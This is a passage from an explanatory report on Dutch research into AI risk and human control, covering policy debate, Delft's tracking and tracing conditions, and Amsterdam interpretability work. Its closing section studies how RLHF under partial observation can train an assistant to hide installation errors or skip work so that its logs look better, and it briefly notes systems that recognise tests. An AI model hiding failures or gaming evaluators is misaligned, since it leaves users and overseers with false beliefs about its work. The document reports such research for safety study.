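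The Rathenau Instituut's later work covers other dangers. The intelligence service AIVD asked the institute how changes in the way people interact would affect the AIVD's task of protecting the country. *Signalen voor de toekomst* (December 2025) opens with a near future in which people have chatbots as friends, and asks how the service could spot someone radicalising alone in an attic if all messages were encrypted. Its English summary, *Signals for the Future* (Wals, Karstens and colleagues, 2025), raises the possibility that people will communicate mainly through platforms run by powerful technology companies. The institute's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, a successor to its 2021 review of digital policy, probably also addresses the power of these companies, since its first chapter is about reducing digital dependence.

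### The government's position on generative AI

The Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use* urges organisations and citizens to ask themselves whether they can use the technology responsibly. The government was more enthusiastic about generative AI. Its provisional rules for its own staff, in a letter to the Tweede Kamer from the 2023–2024 parliamentary year, encouraged experiments but required officials to carry out a risk analysis before each new use, covering data protection and the effects of the algorithm.

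Later in the same parliamentary year, the Dutch government issued a broader policy, the *Overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*. Its six lines of action are working with others, following developments closely, making and applying laws, increasing knowledge, innovating with generative AI, and strict supervision. The lines on laws, international cooperation and supervision overlap with the Rathenau Instituut's advice. The policy also calls for innovation with generative AI, whereas the institute had wanted a public debate on whether the technology was desirable.

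### Whether to act on a disputed risk

The two institutes differ most on whether a government should spend effort on a risk that experts dispute. The WRR largely opposed doing so for AGI. It argued that frightening images distract the public from decisions that already need debate and can turn people against a useful technology. The Rathenau Instituut reported the argument about distraction as the opinion of some experts. Most of its recommendations, including better support for regulators and agreements with developers, would be useful whichever side was right about the risk.

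Campaigners who fear loss of control could object that the WRR's advice came too early, since it was written before ChatGPT and relied on a forecast that put AGI around the year 2100. They could also object that both institutes focused too much on the harms of products people already use, when the systems that worry campaigners most are still in development at a few companies.

Member of parliament Dassen has also complained about a lack of urgency. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy paper he submitted to the House, he wrote that politicians treat AI as just another promising innovation while it rolls over society like a tsunami. This criticism doesn't apply to the WRR, which put AI in the same class as the steam engine.

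The WRR's 2021 report could not fairly be expected to anticipate ChatGPT, but its treatment of AGI is hard to square with its own account of regulation. According to the Collingridge dilemma, a government that waits for certainty may find it too late to change course easily. That is a reason to prepare a little for uncertain dangers, for instance by funding some safety research or asking a coordination centre to follow the dispute. The WRR applied this reasoning to surveillance and market power, where the effects were also uncertain, but not to AGI, which it had already classed as a myth. An event that experts expect in eighty years is not a myth, and their estimate could be wrong by decades in either direction.

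The Rathenau Instituut's neutrality is easier to defend. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes the institute's role as giving society a voice through research and dialogue, which is a good reason to set out a dispute and leave the choice to politicians. The institute also had much more evidence about present harms, since users were reporting errors, bias and deepfakes every day. But a politician who has to divide a research budget learns from the study only that experts disagree, not how much weight each side deserves. An evaluation committee had encouraged the institute to be less modest and take positions more often as an interpreter of public debate.

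By 2026 the government treated some worries about human control of AI as current. Member of parliament Zwinkels had asked about a fast-growing autonomous AI assistant that a news article called a "disaster waiting to happen". In the reply, published in Zwinkels and Aerdts's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (2026), state secretary Aerdts shared experts' concerns about the risks such assistants pose to security, privacy, human control and mental health. Because the assistant was already in use, Aerdts could acknowledge a control problem without taking a position on AGI.

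## Designing for values and human control in Delft and Eindhoven

State secretary Aerdts said in 2026 that autonomous assistants put human control, among other things, at risk. Human control is hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology have tried to do so by asking what a person must know and be able to do before others can fairly hold her responsible for a machine's behaviour. Their answer builds on an older method called value-sensitive design.

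### From values to design requirements

Value-sensitive design means building moral values into a technology from the start. Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, developed the method in the 1990s, with the psychologist Peter Kahn as one of her main collaborators. Designers who use it identify the people a technology affects and the values at stake, study how those people use and judge the technology, and examine which technical choices support or harm those values. For example, programmers who make a web browser accept every tracking cookie without asking the user have made a choice about privacy, even if they never discussed it.

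The Delft philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel developed this into a broader approach called Design for Values. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its aim as integrating moral values proactively. Designers who work this early can still change the product, which avoids one half of the Collingridge dilemma, but they have to foresee how it will affect people.

Because engineers cannot build a value such as privacy directly, Van de Poel (2013), in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, proposed a value hierarchy with three layers. Values are at the top, followed by norms for what designers should do or avoid for the sake of those values, and then by design requirements specific enough to build and test. One of his examples was the design of a chicken farm, according to Delft Design for Values (2018).

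An invented hospital records system shows how the layers connect. The designers start with the value of patient privacy and derive the norm that staff may read a file only if they are treating that patient. They then turn the norm into requirements. Each staff member must log in personally, and the system must open a file only for people on the patient's treatment list and keep a log of each opening. An engineer who wonders why the system needs a log can trace that requirement back to the norm and the value. A critic can also see which layer she disagrees with. She may accept the value but think the norm too strict because it shuts out medical researchers.

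IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farm technology, calls these steps translations. It starts from the value of autonomy, moves to the norm that a system should not manipulate its users' decisions, and ends with requirements such as showing every available option with its pros and cons. None of the steps is a logical deduction, since another team could start from the same value and decide that users are freer with three options than with twenty.

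Values can conflict when a design serves more than one. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at the hospital at night, and the doctor on duty is not on her treatment list. He needs to see her allergies within seconds to treat her safely, but the privacy requirement keeps her file closed to him. The designers could let any doctor open a file in an emergency after entering a reason, and have a privacy officer review each case the next day. Patients would lose a little privacy, but the doctor would get the information in time.

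Van de Poel's example of a conflict between values is the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in Zeeland. Engineers first planned to dam it to protect the land from floods. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected because the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. The engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which kept Zeeland safe and the water salty. A better design cannot always preserve both values, and the hierarchy provides no rule for which should take priority when it can't.

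The method also assumes that designers decide what their product does. This holds for the hospital's engineers, who can write the access rule themselves, but the developers of a large language model can write "do not manipulate users" at the bottom of a hierarchy without knowing how to make the model follow it.

### Tracking and tracing

Delft's best-known application of the approach concerns autonomous machines. Opponents of autonomous weapons had demanded that such weapons remain under "meaningful human control", and many governments liked the phrase, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They thought a person's presence was not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on takes part in the decision to fire, but may have neither the information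 nor the options to decide otherwise.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the debate on free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that she ought to help a stranger in need across the street and still be unable to leave the house, because her decisions do not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people decide and act, and adapted both conditions accordingly.

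The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate people from the final effect. The system must also respond to the relevant facts in its environment.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects because of her role.

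Tracking depends on how a system would behave in different circumstances, so good results on familiar cases are not enough to establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

Tracing allows responsibility to lie with an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. With a machine, the earlier decision may belong to another person, such as a designer who left out a warning or a manager who cut the operators' training.

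A system can meet both conditions and still cause terrible harm. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and it carries out the unlawful attack he wants, the weapon tracks his reasons and the crime traces back to him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable behaviour.

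### A car crash and an autonomous weapon

In 2016 a driver died in a car that was steering itself, after its software mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. The car clearly failed at tracking. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to avoid the truck, but the system did not recognize the truck and so did not act on that reason.

The crash may also fail the tracing condition, depending on what people knew. If the driver understood that the software could overlook a truck and that he had to watch the road, the outcome traces at least partly to him. If he overestimated the software, while the engineers knew its limits but thought supervision was entirely the driver's job, nobody understood both the software and their own responsibility, as tracing requires. A line in the manual making the driver liable would not close that gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would instead study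 whether drivers can supervise such a car, and change training and licences accordingly. They would also consider changing the roads, for instance by adding separate lanes for automated vehicles.

A similar doubt arose in 2018, when an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian, the first such death. A safety driver was on board, but Nyholm (2022) observes in *A new control problem?* that the driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent the accident.

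Tracking is harder for an autonomous weapon because the relevant reasons include the laws of war. A commander may attack combatants but not civilians, and must weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. On a battlefield without clear front lines, the weapon would have to distinguish a civilian from a fighter in civilian clothes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that robots could not do this, and that a weapon that started attacks there without supervision would therefore not be under meaningful human control.

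Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a person can control a weapon from a distance by deciding beforehand where and when to use it, while some critics of these weapons insist that a person must approve every attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets were sufficient for this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed because of the tracing condition. Before each use, a commander would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that place, the risk that an enemy might hack it, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. An official procedure can make her responsible for these judgments even if she is unable to make them.

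They therefore give no blanket verdict on autonomous weapons. A future weapon could meet both conditions if its makers, its users and the rules around it all improved enough. People who think it wrong in principle for a machine to make life-and-death decisions will find this too permissive, and meeting the conditions would not resolve their objection.

### Turning the conditions into engineering

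Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft, proposed four properties that a team could work on. They applied these to an automated car and to a hiring program that scores applicants' recorded video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice.

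Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that the system should have an explicit domain in which it may operate, set by moral as well as technical limits. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather their software can handle. The proposal would also specify what the system ought to do there, just as a hammer's proper use is to drive in nails even though it can serve as a weapon.

People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A driver is in danger if she thinks the car is steering when its software has left the steering to her. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the program may all use different definitions of "teamwork".

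The most consequential property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who is allowed to reject the hiring program's recommendations has authority over it. If she approves them without an explanation of the scores or time to study the candidates, she lacks the ability that this authority requires. The official who received an unexplained risk score in the childcare benefits scandal was in much the same position.

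Finally, every action the software takes should be linked to human decisions. People who make morally important choices about the software should know that they are doing so, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to those choices. This requires records of design and policy decisions, as well as logs of what the software did.

These properties are easier to check than the original conditions, but checking them still takes a lot of judgement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the moral boundaries of a domain will remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. They also consider a value alignment technique that infers people's goals from their behaviour useful but probably insufficient, since people do not plan as rationally as the technique assumes.

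Two Delft experiments published in 2026 tried to measure parts of this. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car controlled its own speed and helped with the steering while it overtook slower traffic on a country road. In every automated drive, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene. There were two modes. Under shared control, the driver and the software turned the wheel together. Under traded control, the software stopped steering when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and gradually took over again after the driver relaxed. After each drive, the participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had felt, how responsible they had felt and whether the car had understood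 their intentions.

Under shared control, drivers reacted to the failure sooner, needed less force and kept a larger margin of time before a collision. The harder drivers and the software pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, longer reaction times were associated with a stronger feeling of control. If this result holds up, a company could not show that drivers are in control by asking them whether they feel in control.

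The evidence is limited because the participants were all 23 to 36 years old and had ties to the university, they had no pedals, and the researchers had warned them that the software might cause collisions. The researchers also detected a driver's first reaction differently in the two modes, which weakens the comparison. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

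The other experiment tested tracking in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) asked three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family whether an automated car should cross a solid double line to overtake a slow cyclist. Each model was run with and without a list of 13 kinds of reasons, such as safety, obeying rules, efficiency and fairness, drawn from interviews with experts. The study took a change in the decision as evidence that the reasons had some effect, because a model's explanation may be made up after the decision.

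The reasons shifted the models' decisions towards those of the experts, most of whom favoured overtaking, but the response was uneven when the researchers varied circumstances such as the distance to oncoming traffic and the time spent behind the cyclist. The experiment was also easier than a road test would be. Before testing those circumstances, Suryana and colleagues chose the model and prompt style that agreed most often with the experts. They also typed the reasons into the prompt, whereas a car would have to recognise when a reason applies.

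An experiment can measure whether a system responds to a given set of reasons, but someone also has to decide whose reasons count. Crossing the line was illegal, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had written that automated cars would have to obey all traffic rules set by the public authority. By that standard, a model that stayed behind the cyclist tracked the right reasons, and one that followed the experts did not.

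### Eindhoven and the value of control

The Delft researchers assume that people should be in control. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who worked at Eindhoven University of Technology before moving to Utrecht, asked in a paper whether such control is always good. He wrote it as part of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a research programme that is funded by the education ministry and NWO and includes Eindhoven, Delft and several other Dutch universities. Eindhoven philosophers, including Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, have also examined the argument for existential risk from AI. Müller and Cannon questioned whether its premises are compatible.

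Nyholm starts from the usual worry about loss of control, which is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951 Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. In this debate, control is valuable because it keeps people safe. Nyholm points out that people value some kinds of control for other reasons and condemn others. Many philosophers regard self-control as a virtue in itself, while complete control over another adult is a grave wrong even if the controller means well.

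He applies both ideas to AI. If a person or an organisation acts through an AI system, as an extension of its own agency, then keeping the system under control is a form of self-control. A hospital that loses control of its diagnostic software fails somewhat as a drunk driver does. But if a robot looks and behaves like a human being, wanting complete control over it resembles wanting to own a person. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever become persons with minds like ours, but he objects that such a relationship would symbolise something wrong, much as violence against a lifelike robot could glorify violence against people.

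That leads to a dilemma, because losing control of a humanlike robot may be dangerous, while keeping control is morally uncomfortable. Nyholm proposes not making robots humanlike without a strong reason. He accepts that a therapy robot for autistic children may need a human form, but sees no such need for the humanoid robot Tesla plans to build for boring work.

This challenge to AI safety is much narrower than the title of his paper might suggest. A symbolic objection has little weight against a serious risk to human life, and it hardly applies to software that runs in a data centre and has no face. The argument would be more pressing if some AI systems had minds that matter morally. Nyholm agrees that complete control over such systems would be wrong but considers the possibility unrealistic.

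### From The Hague to the United Nations

Delft's philosophers took the phrase "meaningful human control" from weapons diplomacy. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Dutch government later took a less confrontational approach by hosting REAIM, a February 2023 summit in The Hague on the responsible military use of AI, where government representatives issued a joint call to action.

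That call led to a resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea submitted to the United Nations, which adopted it on 6 November 2024. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*, it was the first UN resolution on military AI. The United States and China had earlier submitted resolutions on civilian AI.

The resolution is meant to get all countries to discuss the subject more often and in more detail. The government hopes this will lay the foundation for international norms, but its announcement does not mention a ban or use the term "meaningful human control". It describes AI as both dangerous and important for a strong military. Countries that are buying such systems can support a text like that, which helps explain why it was a practical first step and why it constrains them so little.

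The announcement raises the question of who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, which is also the question behind tracing. This overlap does not show that the diplomats relied on the Delft account, since the question had been part of the weapons debate for years. The initiative fits the WRR's call for AI diplomacy, although the WRR had mainly the EU in mind. The initiative came well before the government's international AI strategy of July 2026.

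### Systems more capable than their overseers

A machine can outperform the person in charge of it and still be under meaningful human control. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that react faster than any pilot. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, though he can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can still be responsible in such cases, because the pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. The designers have a duty to make such checks possible. People also understand what the system is for and what it can do to the aircraft.

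An AGI, however, might not meet the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use. If the AGI could find strategies that no developer had thought of, there might be no such person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that systems without such a human link are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". By this standard, even a benevolent superintelligence would not be under meaningful human control if no human understood it.

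Tracking would also be hard to verify. The condition concerns how the system would behave in circumstances that may not yet have occurred, so engineers have to infer this from tests or from the system's inner workings. Suryana and colleagues note that with end-to-end models, engineers cannot see the intermediate steps of a decision and have to rely on behaviour. Behavioural evidence would be much less reliable if a system could recognise a test and adapt to it. The wolf program could not do this, so researchers could detect its reliance on snow by showing it the right photographs.

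The balance proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues supports the same conclusion. As the system's abilities outgrow those of its overseers, they become less able to judge what it is doing, and it is no longer fair to hold them fully responsible for it. Responsibility cannot pass to the machine either, because in this account only humans can bear it. A stop button would preserve the overseers' formal authority, but they would still need to know when to press it.

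Nyholm discusses several responses from the wider literature. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, considers limiting a system's capabilities and aligning it with human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also wants AI to pursue human goals, but warns that people may specify those goals badly, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, is more pessimistic and argues that full control and complete safety may be incompatible, at least in some circumstances. For example, a car that obeyed every spoken order would stop in the middle of a motorway if a passenger told it to.

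Nyholm treats control as a matter of degree. It depends on how far a system follows people's wishes, how well they understand and monitor it, how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change it or shut it down. On this view, people could lose some kinds of control over a highly capable system but keep others, such as being able to switch it off without understanding its plans. The Delft conditions are stricter, since a working off switch would not satisfy tracing if nobody understood what the system could do.

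The Delft account is more useful as a reason for refusing to deploy such a system than as a way to control it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly allow for deciding that AI is unacceptable in some contexts. A hospital or an army can make that decision about a product it is offered. If the danger arises while a company is still training or testing the system, the company or a government with power over it has to decide earlier.

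## University of Amsterdam research on interpretability and learned rewards

Tests alone cannot establish how an AI system would behave in situations it has never encountered, so engineers would also like to predict this from the system's inner workings. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by what happens inside the network, and researchers at the University of Amsterdam have published on it since at least 2017. A smaller Amsterdam effort has worked out mathematically what can go wrong when developers teach a system what people want.

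A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Training sets its parameters, or weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. An engineer can print out all these numbers and still not know what the network is doing, because none of them is labeled with what it represents.

### Probing a network's memory

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), all at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, tried to attach such labels in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They had linguistic and cognitive reasons, since the meaning of a sentence depends on phrases nested inside other phrases, and nobody knew how a network that processes one word at a time handles this nesting.

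They replaced language with arithmetic, where every expression has one meaning. The vocabulary consisted of the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets. They trained 20 copies of a small network whose memory was 15 numbers, updated after each number or symbol it read. Most copies learned to give fairly accurate answers, even for expressions longer than any in their training.

There are at least two ways to solve such an expression while reading from left to right. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately, and puts the earlier result aside until the bracket closes. A cumulative solver keeps one running total for the whole expression and remembers whether the next number should be added or subtracted. For 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the two methods hold different totals along the way:

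| Just read | Recursive total | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 |

To find out which method the network used, Hupkes and her co-authors trained a second model, a diagnostic classifier, to predict these totals from the 15 numbers in memory. If the network works cumulatively, the classifier should be able to recover a 6 from the network's memory just after the 3. The classifier could only take a weighted sum of the 15 numbers, so it could not do the arithmetic itself.

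Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive ones. However, the cumulative classifier did badly on expressions that nest to the right, such as 5 − (2 − (3 + 7)), which should be easy with the cumulative method. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximated the cumulative strategy but differed from it in the details.

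Researchers now usually call this technique probing. It can find information spread over many activations that looking at one activation at a time would miss. Its main weakness is that a probe may find information the network holds but never uses. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens.

### Editing a stored fact

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), De Cao, Aziz and Titov looked for a way to correct false or outdated facts in a language model without the expense of retraining it. All three were at Amsterdam, and De Cao and Titov were also at Edinburgh. One of their models, for example, answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia.

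De Cao and his co-authors trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to change the model's weights so that it answers "Windhoek". The obvious alternative, training the model a little more on the correct answer, changes weights that the model also uses for other questions. KnowledgeEditor receives the question, the old answer, the desired answer and the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each weight would affect the probability of the desired answer. From these it calculates the change to the weights.

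KnowledgeEditor learned to change a model's answer to one question while keeping the probabilities the model gave to answers on other questions the same. In a question-answering test, its edits succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time and preserved 98.7 per cent of the model's other answers. Ordinary retraining of all the layers always produced the desired answer but preserved only 67.6 per cent of the others.

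They also tried a version that kept the change to the weights small but did not require the other answers to stay the same. It preserved only 46.7 per cent of those answers. A small change to a model's weights can therefore alter its behaviour substantially, and an inspector who compared only the weights before and after an update could badly misjudge the update's effect.

An edit should also hold when the question is reworded. If the model answers "Windhoek" to one wording but "Namibia" to "Which city is Namibia's capital?", the editor has changed the response to a single sentence rather than the underlying fact. KnowledgeEditor's corrections carried over to 92.1 per cent of human-written paraphrases, and to 94.5 per cent when its training included paraphrases.

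De Cao and colleagues pointed out that developers could use the method to correct harmful errors, and that malicious users could use it to plant falsehoods. The experiments give limited evidence that it could delete dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because they measured the edited model's answers. A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information and output it in response to a different question.

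### How GPT-2 finds a later year

Michael Hanna, then at Amsterdam, worked on a more detailed kind of explanation that identifies a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for such a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that was tiny by 2023 standards. Ollie Liu was at the University of Southern California, and Alexandre Variengien was an intern at Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation. Hanna and Liu did the work in Redwood's REMIX programme.

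The researchers gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. Any number above 32 is a valid continuation. They calculated the score by adding up the probability the model gave to valid end years and subtracting the total for all other years. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 scored 81.7 per cent, although nobody had trained it specifically to compare numbers.

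GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one, and 12 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at a single word. The researchers used path patching to find out which of these mattered. They ran the model on the normal sentence but fed one component information from an altered sentence, in which the war began in 1701, and let the effects travel only along a chosen path. If the component normally helps rule out years before 1732, it will now rule out almost no years, and the model will start to predict impossible endings such as 1715. If the prediction hardly changes, the component matters little along that path.

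Working backwards from the output, they found a handful of attention heads that attend to the start year and pass it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in the last four layers then use it, and two of them directly raise the probability of every later year. The last MLP mainly favours roughly the first 50 years after the start, which keeps the predicted wars to a plausible length.

The researchers then tested the circuit as a whole by feeding information from the 1701-type sentences to everything outside it. The score fell only from 81.7 to 72.7 per cent, so the circuit alone could produce about nine-tenths of the original score. When they corrupted only the circuit instead, the score dropped to −36.6 per cent, which means the model now gave impossible years a higher total probability than possible ones.

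The same circuit was active in other tasks that involved comparing numbers, so GPT-2 had learned more than a list of dates. Hanna and colleagues did not think the model had full mathematical competence, and placed the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. Researchers can learn little about dangerous behaviour from this result, but it shows that they can sometimes trace a behaviour to particular parts of a model and confirm the explanation by breaking those parts.

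### Faithfulness and attribution patching

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and testing every connection separately requires a lot of computation even in a small model. GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 connections between its components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) proposed a faster method in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle were at Amsterdam, and Yonatan Belinkov was at the Technion in Israel.

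A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way on a task after researchers corrupt every connection outside the circuit. An unfaithful circuit may describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses.

A competent model continues the phrase "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. The corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". To test a proposed circuit, the researchers run the model on the plural sentence but replace the signals on all connections outside the circuit with those from the singular sentence, so most of the model is working from the wrong input. If the model still predicts "are" over "is" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful.

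They turn this into a score, (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the whole model's performance on the normal input, b′ is its performance on the corrupted input, and m is the circuit's performance. Suppose performance is measured as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and the model gets 0.6 on the normal sentence and −0.5 on the corrupted one. A circuit that gets 0.49 then has a faithfulness of 0.99/1.1, or 0.9. Hanna and his co-authors looked for circuits that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 or 2 per cent of its connections, or about 325 to 650 connections in GPT-2 small.

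An existing shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of all connections at once. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and normal signals by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to a tiny change in the signal. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. But it measures the sensitivity only at the normal input, where it may be misleading.

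In a simplified example, a connection carries the signal 2 on the normal sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. The model's error is zero while the signal is above 1, and rises steadily to 3 as the signal falls from 1 to 0. Corrupting the connection would therefore raise the error by 3. But the shortcut multiplies the change in signal, −2, by the slope of the error at 2, which is zero, so it estimates that corrupting the connection has no effect.

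Hanna and his co-authors addressed this with an existing method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are −3, −3, 0, 0 and 0, which average −1.2. Multiplying by −2 gives an estimate of 2.4, much closer to the true value of 3. In a real model, the researchers blended the numerical forms of the two sentences, ran the model on each blend, and found that five blends were enough.

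They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. One task concerned gender bias, the model's tendency to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The new method's circuits were at least as faithful as the old shortcut's, and more faithful on many tasks, but slowly testing each connection still sometimes found more faithful circuits than both.

Earlier studies had judged such shortcuts by how much their circuits overlapped with circuits researchers had already found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful, because it may lack a few essential connections.

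Faithfulness has limits as a safety measure. Researchers measure it on one task with one way of corrupting the input, so a faithful circuit for verb agreement does not show how the same model behaves when someone asks it for a password. They must also know in advance which behaviour they want to explain, so the test does not cover the unforeseen behaviour that worries campaigners most.

The field has moved quickly since these results, and the models studied were far smaller than current ones. Hanna's later work appears to have moved closer to the question of how models plan their output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a paper by an M. Hanna on circuits that reveal latent planning in language models, meaning preparation for words the model has yet to write. The reference gives no affiliation, so it does not establish that he did this work at Amsterdam.

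### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Developers adjust chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that these people could see everything the system did. But a chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a programming assistant may run hundreds of commands and report only a summary.

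Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Leon Lang was at Amsterdam, and the other five authors were at the University of California, Berkeley. Lang and the machine learning researcher Tim Bakker also took part in the 2023 public debate on AI risk.

In their model, the system produces a sequence of events with a true value, and the evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log file. She considers which sequences could have produced that log, gives each a probability and works out the average value. If log A seems better than log B by an amount d, she chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how reliably she picks the log she thinks is better. A standard RLHF program treats her choices as judgements of what happened. It therefore trains the system to maximise how good its work looks to her, even if she answers an unlimited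 number of questions.

One of their examples is an assistant that has to install a driver for a graphics chip and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10. A failed installation loses 5 points. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages, but a hidden failure loses 6 points because the user dislikes having errors hidden. In one case they tested, CUDA installs successfully half the time.

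If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. Suppose she considers these equally likely. She then values such a log at −2. The assistant's three options compare as follows:

| After installing the driver | True average value | Value as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
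| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An installation that shows its errors would serve the user best, but RLHF selects one that hides them. When an installation fails, a log that shows the error is worth −4, while a log that hides it looks to the evaluator like −2. With β set at 1, she would prefer the hidden error 88 per cent of the time. RLHF would teach the assistant to show errors only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a log with no error messages meant a hidden failure.

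Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The system makes people overestimate it more than they would under the best possible behaviour, and it looks better as a result. Training rewards behaviour that leaves people with false beliefs, but the definition does not require the system to intend this.

The other failure is overjustification, in which the system wastes effort proving that it has done well. A doctoral student who meets her supervisor for an hour a week might spend the entire meeting describing last week's work, which would keep her supervisor better informed but leave no time to plan the next step.

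The paper illustrates this failure with an installation example involving Python, a programming language, and NumPy, a package of mathematical tools for it. Having Python alone scores 1 point, having both scores 6, and a failed attempt to add NumPy reduces the total to 0. A successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can produce a long report instead, which loses 1 point for annoying the user. If the installation works half the time, the quiet version averages 3 points and the wordy one 2.5.

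A suspicious evaluator, who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that silence means success, values a silent log at 1.5. The quiet installation then appears to be worth only 0.75 on average, so RLHF selects the wordy one. A trusting evaluator, who puts the chance at 90 per cent, creates a worse problem. This evaluator values a silent log at 5.5, and the assistant can produce one every time by not installing NumPy at all, even though skipping the installation has a true value of only 1.

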